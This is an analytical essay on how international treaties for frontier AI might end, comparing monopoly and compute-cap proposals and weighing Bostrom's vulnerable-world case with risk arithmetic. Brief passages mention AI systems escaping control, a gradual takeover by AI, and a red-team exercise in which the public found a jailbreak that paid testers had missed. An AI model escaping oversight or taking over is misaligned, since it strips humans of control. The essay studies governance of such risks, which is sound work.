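None of these treaties defines when its purpose has been met and it lapses. Their exit clauses mainly cover a party that wants to leave before then. A treaty's stated duration is also a poor guide to how long it lasts. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had unlimited duration, but the United States left it after thirty years, while the NPT originally had a fixed term and is now 56 years old.

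Finke's sample is small, and the absence of a success clause is less discouraging than it looks, because the drafters of the nuclear and biological treaties, like the consultants in 1946, had no scientific result to wait for. The founders of an AI treaty might have one, though they would have to draft the clause without a precedent.

The paper judges possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy means that the condition tracks whether the risks have been dealt with, even when companies try to satisfy only its letter or others try to keep the limits in place. Verifiability means that everyone can tell when the condition has been met, using evidence that all signatories trust. Preservation of sovereignty means that states keep a plausible way out if their view of the risks changes. Precedent means that earlier treaties have used the condition successfully. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed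 by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect it to raise economic growth substantially.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
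| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's qualitative judgments. A fixed date scores low on accuracy because developers could spend the agreement's last years preparing a burst of new work for when it lapses. A record without incidents is weak evidence because the dangerous systems did not exist during that period. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could also stage an incident.

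Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to withstand shocks, scores high on accuracy. Finke sketches several ways to measure it. A council of experts could give its approval, researchers could prove mathematically that a class of AI systems meets safety requirements, or paid attackers could try and fail to make a capable model produce harmful output. In one such exercise, testers spent 3,000 hours without finding an attack that worked on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. Finke does not think any of these measures would be enough alone.

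The recommendation is therefore to postpone the choice. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them that would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it. A party could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

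Finke's plan is modeled on the ozone treaty of 1985, which committed states to research and left binding cuts to a protocol two years later. Because AI moves much faster, Finke puts the restrictions first and uses the research to settle when to lift them. An obvious weakness is that the plan's central element has no grade for accuracy, the quality Finke values most, because nobody has yet written the conditions for lifting the restrictions. A lasting deadlock would also end the limits even if nobody had shown that further development was safe, whereas the NPT, by Graham's reading, would have continued through a deadlock.

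### From a compute cap to a monopoly

Finke writes about a cap on training compute that applies to everyone, not a monopoly, and assumes that China and the NATO countries sign while some weaker AI powers stay outside. Much of the reasoning still applies to an exclusive developer. In both cases, a success clause has no precedent and a fixed date is a weak measure of risk. The idea of loosening in steps also transfers easily. The founders could raise the threshold above which only the organisation may train models, returning less advanced work to companies and governments while keeping the frontier closed.

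Replacing a cap with an exclusive developer would change more about how members verify preparedness. Under a cap, nobody builds the most capable systems, so researchers have to guess how safety methods would work on them. An exclusive developer could test those methods on the systems themselves, but most of the evidence for ending the monopoly would then come from the organisation that stood to lose it. Members would need outside evaluators with full access to its models, or they would have to rely on the organisation's own claims.

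The four months' notice of withdrawal would not suit a monopoly well. Finke bases it on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that signatories could stay ahead if an outsider suddenly started building one. This works under a cap because the signatories still have AI companies that can speed up. Members of a monopoly would have closed theirs, and four months is little time to rebuild a laboratory. They would respond better to an outsider by letting the organisation itself move faster. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

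Finke, like Scher and colleagues, treats the creation of a global AI project as a possible reason to relax a cap. The project could go ahead cautiously while everyone else remained under the original limits. The general halt would then end and the project's monopoly would begin. Creating the project therefore could not also be the condition for ending the monopoly, so the founders would have to negotiate a separate one.

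## How long exclusivity lasts in published proposals

Among the main published proposals for an exclusive AI developer, only Forethought's draft treaty sets a deadline, and that deadline is for a new agreement, which need not end the monopoly. The other proposals either don't say how long exclusivity would last or name conditions for ending the restrictions without requiring anyone to act once those conditions are met. Some proposals would set up the single developer immediately, while others would first halt frontier development everywhere and allow a joint project to begin only once research had made it safe enough.

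### Monopoly first, with no end date

In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed MAGIC, a consortium whose laboratory alone would be allowed to do large training runs. Their paper gives no date or condition for lifting the ban on everyone else. The ban could start with the United States and a few other countries that oversee most frontier development. They would forbid large training runs at home, then use those bans as the basis for a treaty creating the laboratory.

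Under the MAGIC proposal, the laboratory could begin with narrow systems for particular scientific problems, such as finding new medicines, and move on to general-purpose systems if its work proved safe enough. Member states could then use those systems and share the economic gains. Outside developers would have to stay out of frontier development whether the laboratory expanded its work or halted it after a failed safety proof.

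The paper gives mixed hints about the longer term. It expresses the hope that MAGIC can "lay the groundwork for long-term, safe regulation of advanced AI", which suggests that ordinary regulation might eventually take over. But it also proposes controls on chips to make the moratorium last, and non-compete clauses to stop the laboratory's scientists from joining similar projects after they leave. A government that wanted to restart its own industry might find that many of the best-qualified people had agreed not to work in it.

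The Montreal Protocol, one of the proposal's historical precedents, offers a way to reconcile these hints. Under the protocol, countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and industry switched to safer substitutes. Companies could go on making refrigerators while the ban on the old chemicals stayed in place. MAGIC is likewise supposed to find safer designs to replace today's "black-box" models, whose internal workings nobody understands well. If it succeeded, states could keep the old method banned permanently and open the new one to everyone.

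Hausenloy and colleagues do not take this step, and it might be difficult for a reason they raise themselves. They warn that releasing a technique that gets the same ability from a smaller model could make the largest existing models far more capable. They would therefore vet the laboratory's research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states. Some of its best results might be too dangerous to publish while anyone outside still had a large model, and keeping them secret would prolong the laboratory's lead.

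The original MAGIC paper lacks an end condition, but one of its three authors soon supplied one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) describes the consortium as a way to hold back "godlike" AI until experts and policymakers are confident that it can be safe. This leaves open whether anyone besides MAGIC could then build it.

*Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, would also have MAGIC certify regulators. Companies could develop models below the prohibited level but above a lower "danger threshold" if a certified regulator reviewed their work. States could end MAGIC's monopoly on the most advanced models but keep this second role, in which case MAGIC would certify the regulators of its new competitors.

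*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals published since 2023, describes two other plans that would give one laboratory a monopoly up to a limit and ban work beyond it. Bilge would reserve models trained with between 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, and forbid anyone, including the laboratory, to exceed the upper figure. Cass-Beggs and colleagues set the limits by risk instead of computing power. An international laboratory would handle work above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could do work with "unacceptable" risk "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". The laboratory could then presumably attempt more, but the new mechanisms would not by themselves entitle anyone else to do the work reserved for it.

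### An interim monopoly with a deadline for talks

The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's note, described his treaty as "the basis of an interim arrangement". Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. The 2045 deadline would apply even if AGI were never developed.

The earlier date depends on what counts as AGI, which a committee would decide in cases of doubt. AI might take over most AI research well before it meets MacAskill's definition, which also requires it to do the work of plumbers and surgeons for less money. The intelligence explosion could then be far advanced before the five years began. This suits MacAskill's purpose, because he wants the monopoly mainly to slow development during the intelligence explosion, but it also means the monopoly could last much longer than "five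 years" suggests.

The draft leaves the definitive arrangements open. Members could dissolve the organisation, turn it into one developer among several, or make its monopoly permanent, and the treaty has no default rule if they miss the deadline. They could also loosen the monopoly earlier, by a two-thirds vote to publish a model's weights, hand the intellectual property to private companies or amend the treaty. The organisation could also raise the 10^27 FLOP limit.

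MacAskill's list of aims helps explain why the time limit is so loose. He ranks them roughly by importance, with political feasibility first and "at least a short-term monopoly" second. The last is to avoid locking in major decisions "where possible". An interim treaty serves that last aim by leaving the permanent design to people who will know more about AI, though it also leaves them the hardest part of the negotiation.

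He has since lost some confidence in the project as a whole. When Forethought published the note in January 2026, he described it as work in progress on a line of research he did not plan to pursue. He still tentatively considered an international project the best feasible option, but he explained in a footnote that he had grown more hesitant. He had become more hopeful about commercial incentives, and he thought it more likely that a "software-only" intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms without more or better chips, would be relatively muted.

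A short monopoly is most useful if the dangerous period is short, because a pause of a few months could then cover much of it. In a muted explosion, where progress speeds up more gently, the risky period may last many years, and founders would need a longer monopoly to cover the same share of it. But gentler progress would also give companies and governments more time to respond without a monopoly, and MacAskill seems to draw this conclusion. He remains more confident that someone should work out good versions of the project in advance, in case an event suddenly changes what politicians will accept.

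### Prohibition first

Miotti's treaty reverses the order of steps in MAGIC. States would first ban all training above 10^24 FLOP, as well as human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of the computing power used. They would then negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, which would enforce the ban and study how to control very powerful systems. The agency could lift the compute limit if it acquired "compelling evidence" that "they", apparently meaning the agency, could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

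Few proposals state a condition this plainly, but this one leaves open whether the compute limit would be lifted for everyone or only for the agency. Evidence that one secure agency can build superintelligence safely does not show that a dozen competing companies could, so lifting the limit for everyone on that evidence would be reckless. Lifting it only for the agency would create a monopoly that the treaty never describes. The agency's power also covers only the compute limit, so the outright ban on human-level AI would remain until states changed the treaty. If states never agreed on an agency, nobody would hold the power to lift the limit. A yearly conference would still review the limit, but Miotti expects it to fall over time.

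In 2024, the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan. In the first phase, countries would adopt laws and institutions designed to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. In the second, international institutions would keep secret projects or rivalry between states from causing those controls to collapse. In the third, researchers would develop the science needed for powerful AI under human control, including designs that are safe from the start and ways to measure intelligence.

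*A Narrow Path* seeks a response that would solve the problem for "at least 20 years". This is a minimum for how long the controls must hold, not an expiry date, and the plan gives no length for its second and third phases. It also includes an international laboratory, GUARD. One reader took the core idea to be a kind of Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, which would make GUARD an exclusive developer within a wider prohibition. If the first phase binds everyone, GUARD could not build superintelligence in those twenty years either. Its exclusive right to more advanced work would matter most in the third phase, which has no stated end.

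Readers doubted that the first phase could last so long. One argued that governments cannot easily stop better algorithms by watching large data centres. Another thought a rule against AI systems improving other AI systems would be too unpopular to adopt. The authors replied that this rule would exempt human-written software and cover only systems that computers find through mathematical optimisation. But a further comment pointed out that this description seems to fit nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT. Governments would then have to defend a very broad restriction for two decades.

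The most detailed proposal that starts with prohibition comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. It would ban new training above 10^24 FLOP and restrict research into better algorithms. People could keep using existing models, including the many trained with more computing power than that. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, developers had trained about thirty models with more than ten times the limit by 2025.

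Scher and colleagues do not fix the length of the halt. They think that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially and might still be too short, so they want governments to prepare for a long one that could end early. They suggest lifting the restrictions when four things are in place:

- alignment researchers have a record of solving problems that stretches over years;
- experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence;
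- strong controls exist on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models;
- a globally monitored development project exists and proceeds with due caution.

Political leaders might add requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power.

None of these conditions appears in the articles on revision and duration. Article XV gives the agreement "unlimited duration", so the halt is permanent in legal form, although MIRI intends it to be temporary. Under Article XIV, an Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus and must hold a review conference every three years. Other members may attend the conference and recommend amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them. The United States and China would make up the Council initially and, MIRI adds, "perhaps ultimately". Together they could therefore end the halt without meeting the conditions, and either could keep it in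 force by refusing to amend the agreement.

Critics say the plan has no real way to end exclusivity. Its defenders answer that nobody can yet write a useful test for safe superintelligence, so a standing council should judge the evidence when it arrives. This is a fair reason to omit precise technical criteria, but a less convincing one for leaving the Council with no duty to decide, since drafters could impose that duty without knowing what the evidence will look like.

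A state could not return to frontier development by withdrawing from the treaty. It would have to claim that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and give twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Most treaties leave a departing state free to resume what they had prohibited, but this one would first remove the equipment needed to do so. Scher and colleagues concede that enforcement would be hard, and cite North Korea, which left the NPT and continued its bomb programme despite sanctions.

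An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same terms on duration and withdrawal but is much harder to amend. Every member would have to accept a change or, if the Council had recommended it, not reject it within ninety days. One small country could have kept the halt in force against the wishes of all the others. But a majority of the fifteen-member Council could approve changes to the compute limits, so members could have loosened the ban considerably without amending the treaty's main text. The later draft gives the power to amend to Washington and Beijing, which makes both an orderly end and a premature one easier because only two governments would have to agree.

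Scher and colleagues give two more examples of treaties that ended despite their unlimited duration. In 1994, governments replaced the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with a new agreement that kept its rules and founded the World Trade Organization. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. A halt on AI could give way to a successor, in this case a joint project, as the trade agreement did, or break down as the nuclear treaty did. Scher and colleagues admit that a government might one day have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence itself.

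The proposal says little about what follows an orderly end. In its illustrative sequence of six stages, the halt takes effect in the fourth, countries work on alignment and the social effects of AI in the fifth, and "the world" puts the solutions into practice in the sixth. The proposal does not specify who would build the first superintelligence, or whether the monitored project would be the only one allowed.

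Finke assumes that such a project would have no lawful rivals, and doubts that governments would readily create it. The project could become powerful relative to any single member, so founding it would be an unusual goal for a state. If the agreement also required a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the halt for everyone by not joining. So the last of MIRI's suggested conditions could remain unmet for political reasons long after researchers had met the technical ones.

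### Partial and gradual monopolies

A frontier project could also start alongside others and become exclusive later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a plan for an American-led partnership between allied governments and companies. If the partnership went well, the remaining private and national projects could join it, reducing the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. The partnership would get the newest chips first. After training a frontier model on them, it could sell or transfer the chips to licensed users in participating countries. Other developers could build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models.

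This monopoly would have no fixed term, but the partnership would control each generation of chips only temporarily. Its lead would last as long as newer chips kept arriving and the partnership kept getting them first. The plan acknowledges that the merger has drawbacks, including more bureaucracy, less freedom for the few companies involved, and a risk that one approach to training would crowd out the others.

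A scheme circulated in 2026 would loosen control over running AI systems while keeping control over building them. A new international organisation would gather most frontier computing power into a few monitored sites and supervise all AI research above a compute threshold. As the situation became more stable, countries would regain some of the computing power, but only to run the organisation's models for approved purposes. The organisation would gradually move towards monitoring, but these changes need not end its exclusive control over frontier development. The ban on outside development would widen over time, because the threshold would fall as algorithms improved.

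Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with no exclusive developer. Developers could train models above a compute threshold if they accepted rigorous oversight, including audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development when it judged the risks unacceptable. Because the pause would depend on the risk, the treaty would not need a separate rule for opening the field to other companies.

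### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who may develop frontier AI | Whom it bars | Stated duration | What ends the restriction | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | MAGIC | Everyone else above 10^24 FLOP | None | Nothing stated | Perhaps long-term regulation |
| Global compute cap (Miotti) | Nobody at first | Everyone above 10^24 FLOP | None, with yearly reviews | Evidence that the agency can build safely | Unspecified |
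| *A Narrow Path* | GUARD, short of superintelligence | Everyone from building superintelligence | At least 20 years for the first phase | Nothing stated | Stable institutions, then controlled development |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | The organisation's contractors | Others above 10^27 FLOP, unless they have approval | Interim, until five years after AGI or 2045 | A definitive agreement | Whatever members agree |
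| MIRI's agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Nobody | Everyone above 10^24 FLOP | Unlimited in law, potentially decades in practice | Consensus of the Executive Council | Perhaps a monitored global project |
| Allied partnership (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*) | Eventually, mostly the partnership | Rivals without early access to new chips | None for the merger | Nothing stated | Licensed users receive older chips |
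| Pooled computing power (2026) | The organisation | Everyone else above a falling threshold | None for development | Nothing stated | Countries run the organisation's models |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Developers under oversight | Developers whose work poses unacceptable risk | No exclusive right | Acceptable risk | Development resumes |

Ordinary companies would have to stay out of frontier AI development until the monopoly ends, and a plan that starts with a prohibition before moving to a single project would also keep them out during the prohibition. A twenty-year halt followed by a project with a ten-year exclusive right would exclude them for thirty years. Supporters of starting with a prohibition discuss its length in some depth but hardly mention how long the project's exclusive right would last.

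MIRI's four conditions were also written for ending a prohibition. For that, it may be enough to show that one careful developer can build advanced AI safely, but before ending a monopoly, states would need to know that many competing developers could do so, including some with less money, weaker security or worse intentions. A safety method that works only when developers can proceed slowly might therefore justify ending a prohibition but not a monopoly. Of the four conditions, only strong controls on misuse and proliferation deal directly with what happens when more people have the technology.

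One reason for these gaps is that most of these writers are still trying to persuade governments to begin. As Finke observes, early work naturally concentrated on the restrictions themselves. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside the legal rules that a ban would need. Guerreschi, whose Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI campaigns for a US-China treaty, is also concerned with how an agreement starts, and wants to succeed where the 1946 plan failed by using a better treaty-making method.

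MAGIC leaves the duration unspecified, which is understandable in a policy paper. But if negotiators turned it into a treaty without a clause on termination or withdrawal, the default rules of the Vienna Convention would generally require every member's consent to end it. The founders would then have created a nearly permanent monopoly without arguing for one.

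## The singleton argument for permanent control

None of these proposals argues for a permanent monopoly. The best case for permanence draws on two papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about how a civilisation might survive its own inventions. Neither paper proposes an AI monopoly, but together they supply most of the reasoning for a permanent one.

### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

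The definition does not depend on how the agency treats people. A democratic world republic and a world dictatorship could both be singletons. So could a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, even if it only guaranteed security and people hardly noticed it from day to day. A singleton might not need a government. A moral code could require its followers to favour one another. Once enough people followed it, everyone else would gain by joining, and the code, if sufficiently detailed, could then coordinate behaviour across the world.

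All of these can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom mentions arms races, a scramble to colonise space that would use up its resources, and a single state or group using a technological lead to harm everyone else.

An exclusive AI developer would at first have supreme authority only over AI development. Its member states would still levy their own taxes and command their own armies, so it would not yet be a singleton. But its authority would be enough to end the race to develop AI. The argument for permanence therefore doesn't require a world government, though the developer might become one if its AI gave it a large enough lead.

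### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom imagines that anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. Governments could hardly have confiscated all the glass and batteries. Among billions of people able to destroy a city, some would have done so out of hatred, for extortion, or out of curiosity. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

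The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns, and there is no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so would greatly harm them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

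AI might give small groups a cheap weapon, as the easy bomb would. It might also push powerful actors into risks that none of them wants to take. Bostrom supposes that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Companies and governments racing to build AI they may not be able to control are in much the same position.

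He considers four responses. Halting all technological progress would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe, though giving up particular dangerous lines of work can make sense. Changing people's motives would not help much against a weapon that a single person could use to destroy civilisation. That leaves far stronger policing within countries and far stronger governance between them. To show how far policing might have to go, he describes a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones that software monitors. At $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. He does not recommend the scheme or say whether the benefits of such powers outweigh their dangers.

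A monopoly on frontier AI would be much less intrusive than the tags. It is closer to another of Bostrom's suggestions, that a few closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis as a service so that people would not need their own machines. But as training methods improve and the compute threshold falls, a permanent ban might eventually need surveillance much more like the tags.

A vulnerability ends if people find an affordable way to prevent the damage. If no such protection is possible, and people don't forget how to make the weapon, the world becomes "permanently vulnerable". Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

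### From a vulnerable world to a permanent monopoly

Applied to frontier AI, these ideas lead to an argument with five premises:

1. Each independent developer has some chance of causing a catastrophe every year.
2. That chance does not fall to near zero with time.
3. Defences cannot keep up with the dangers.
4. One controlled developer carries less total risk than many independent ones.
5. The monopoly's own dangers do not outweigh this saving.

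If all five are true, ending the monopoly would raise the risk whenever it happened, so the monopoly should never end.

Small yearly risks add up across developers and over time. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten developers each have an independent 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.998^10, or about 98%, over one year. Over 50 years it falls to 0.998^500, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of catastrophe. A single developer with the same yearly risk would have a 1 − 0.998^50, or about 9.5%, chance of causing a catastrophe over 50 years.

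A monopoly would also create its own dangers, such as abuse of its power. If these added about 1.8% a year, the single developer would be as dangerous as the ten.

The example assumes a very high level of risk. By comparison, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 from all causes, a figure David Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*. If each developer's yearly risk were 0.02%, ten of them would produce a 9.5% chance of catastrophe over 50 years and one would produce a 1% chance. A monopoly would then lose its advantage if it added only 0.18 percentage points of risk a year. People who think independent development is fairly safe should therefore tolerate much less danger from a monopoly.

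### Yearly risk or a single transition

The yearly calculation may be the wrong one for AI. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains Bostrom's distinction between state and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid impact, grows the longer people are exposed to it. A step risk comes from moving into a new state and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar point about superintelligence, quoting Talbot Page that "there is only one 'trial'". If humanity survived the arrival of superintelligence, that danger would be over, and a monopoly would be needed only for the transition.

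But developers may have to take many such steps, because each new generation of models could be dangerous in a way the last was not. Alignment failure is also only one possible catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes several largely independent ones, including the misuse of AI that obeys its users and a gradual takeover by such systems. People might prevent misuse for years and then fail when the technology, the institutions or the people in charge change. Catastrophic misuse might even become more likely if researchers learned that AI systems were unlikely to take over.

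*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers would not slow down on their own as the danger grew. In its model, the catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, so a higher risk does not stop the race. It also cites work by Growiec and Prettner, who find that people facing a greater risk of extinction become more impatient and invest less in preventing it.

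The first premise is therefore more convincing for misuse than for loss of control, which reliable alignment might largely end.

### Attack and defence

Even if dangerous AI spread widely, good enough defences could keep the damage small. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, uses simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both, more investment by both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. An article in War on the Rocks, a security-policy magazine, explains this for software. When both sides get better at finding flaws, attackers at first find more that the defenders have missed. Eventually the defenders find every flaw, leaving attackers nothing to exploit.

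Recent evidence on cybersecurity fits this pattern, at least for its early stage. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), AI will probably favour attackers in the near term because it can quickly find a flaw and write code to exploit it, while defenders still have to check alerts, coordinate teams and repair systems that depend on one another. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that in June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies told companies to act within months, not years. In the longer run, the National Academies think defenders could gain a lasting advantage by using AI to monitor and repair their own systems continuously, because they can see those systems better than an attacker can. The National Academies also doubt that restrictions on access to the best models will last. If they are right on both points,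 a permanent monopoly would be less necessary and harder to maintain.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom's work of the same name, he says he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who calculated that nuclear weapons and AK-47s have about the same lethality per dollar, and said that heavier weapons need large support teams. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* makes a similar argument from the lack of a long-run trend in conflict deaths. Commenters replied that its graph uses a logarithmic scale, which makes changes of several orders of magnitude look modest. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* adds that conflict deaths do not measure the balance between attack and defence.

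History is also a poor guide to a technology whose first serious failure might be a catastrophe. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* points out that people usually make a technology safer by releasing early versions and learning from what goes wrong, which they cannot do in this case. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that attackers have a further advantage because their AI can break laws that defensive AI has to obey. An attacker that won in one critical area might then overcome the defences in all the others. The post concludes that the balance is uncertain, and that a world with many AI developers could be in danger even after researchers had solved alignment.

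The case for lasting control is probably stronger for AI that helps people make biological weapons than for AI that helps them hack. A company can repair its software in hours, but immunizing eight billion people would take much longer.

### One developer against ten

The calculation assumed that the ten developers would fail independently. But they hire from the same pool of researchers, use similar training methods and copy one another's safety techniques, so a mistake in one laboratory may well exist in all of them. If a single shared flaw were the only source of danger, and it struck all of them at once, the chance of catastrophe over 50 years would be 9.5% with ten developers, the same as under a monopoly.

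A mixture of shared and independent risks is more realistic. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance that a shared flaw causes a catastrophe, and a further 0.1% chance that each developer causes one through its own mistakes. Ten developers would then have a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe within 50 years, compared with 63% if all their risks were independent. A single developer would have a 9.5% chance in either case. Shared flaws therefore reduce a monopoly's advantage over competition, but they do not by themselves make it worse.

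Variety among developers can also help, but only if other developers can contain one developer's failure. If one company's model began attacking computer networks, models with a different design might detect it and help stop it. A world that ran on one developer's models could have the same weakness everywhere. If nobody could contain the catastrophe, each additional developer would only add another chance of causing it.

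Rivals also monitor one another. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competitors have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research to look more responsible, and that they have the expertise to expose malpractice. Forethought guessed, with little confidence, that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It also expected China to respond to a merger by speeding up, which China would have less reason to do as a member of an international developer. But an international monopoly would have even fewer outside experts to check its work than a Western one.

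*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a careless central project could damage national security more than leaving things as they are. The margin of 1.8% a year in the example leaves a lot of room for error, but an organisation that nobody else was competent to criticise might make enough mistakes to erase it. Defenders of a central project can answer that it would have more time for safety tests and could give outside evaluators full access. But Forethought notes that a single project could drop such arrangements more easily than companies can escape competition.

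### The monopoly's own dangers

Bostrom himself gives the main objection to trusting a single authority. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it or intervene, its people can emigrate, and reformers can point to neighbours who live better. None of these remedies would work in a bad singleton, where, Bostrom writes, "all the eggs are in one basket". An AI monopoly would leave separate states in place, so most of the remedies would survive at first. But they would be missing within frontier AI, where researchers who disagreed with the organisation would have no rival to join and governments would have no working alternative to copy.

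Founders could preserve some variety. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within itself, and an AI monopoly could likewise run several research teams with different methods. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that sharing control among several governments would make autocracy less likely, because the others could oppose any member that became more authoritarian.

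Nobody can confidently say whether these precautions would keep the added danger below 1.8% a year, or below 0.18%, because the possible harms include tyranny and permanently locked-in mistakes, for which there are no useful statistics. Hanson complains that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger governance without looking equally hard for new harms, and worries that weighing one extreme and unlikely scenario against another may be very hard. This uncertainty counts more against a permanent monopoly than against a short one, since members would bear the unknown danger for longer.

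### If the danger passes

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that if a yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain, however small the risk is. A civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if its risk falls fast enough for the total over all future years to stay finite. For example, if the ten developers' combined risk of about 2% a year halved every decade, the chance that they ever caused a catastrophe would be only about one in four.

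If the yearly risk from each developer never falls, a permanent monopoly only postpones disaster. A single developer with a constant 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe would reach a 63% chance after 500 years, the same as ten such developers would after 50. Supporters of permanence therefore have to believe that a monopoly could make its own work steadily safer while independent developers could not.

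Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect the risk to fall. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they will pay more for safety. The risk could then rise before it declines, as some economists think pollution does. A 2025 version of the paper, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, adds that halting progress is not safe if a risky technology already exists. Progress may bring protection sooner, so a monopoly that delayed progress for too long could increase the total risk.

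Thorstad doubts that the world will become safe in this way. He criticises an earlier version of the model for treating consumption as the source of danger, when the main worry is new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth. And each country would rather let the others pay to protect everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model survives his criticism. But it still assumes a planner who chooses safety policy for the whole society, which ten competing developers do not have. The model therefore gives more reason to expect falling risk under a common authority than under unregulated competition. That authority could be a regulator, however, and would not have to build the AI itself.

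Now suppose that better alignment and defences cut each developer's yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.01% after year 15. The table shows the chance of catastrophe over 50 years, excluding dangers from the monopoly itself.

| Arrangement | Risk stays at 0.2% | Risk falls to 0.01% after year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers throughout | 63.2% | 28.5% |
| Monopoly for 15 years, then ten developers | 51.8% | 6.3% |
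| Permanent monopoly | 9.5% | 3.3% |

The temporary monopoly provides almost nine-tenths of the benefit of a permanent one if the risk falls, but only about a fifth if the risk stays the same. The case for permanence therefore depends on the second premise, that independent development will never become safe enough.

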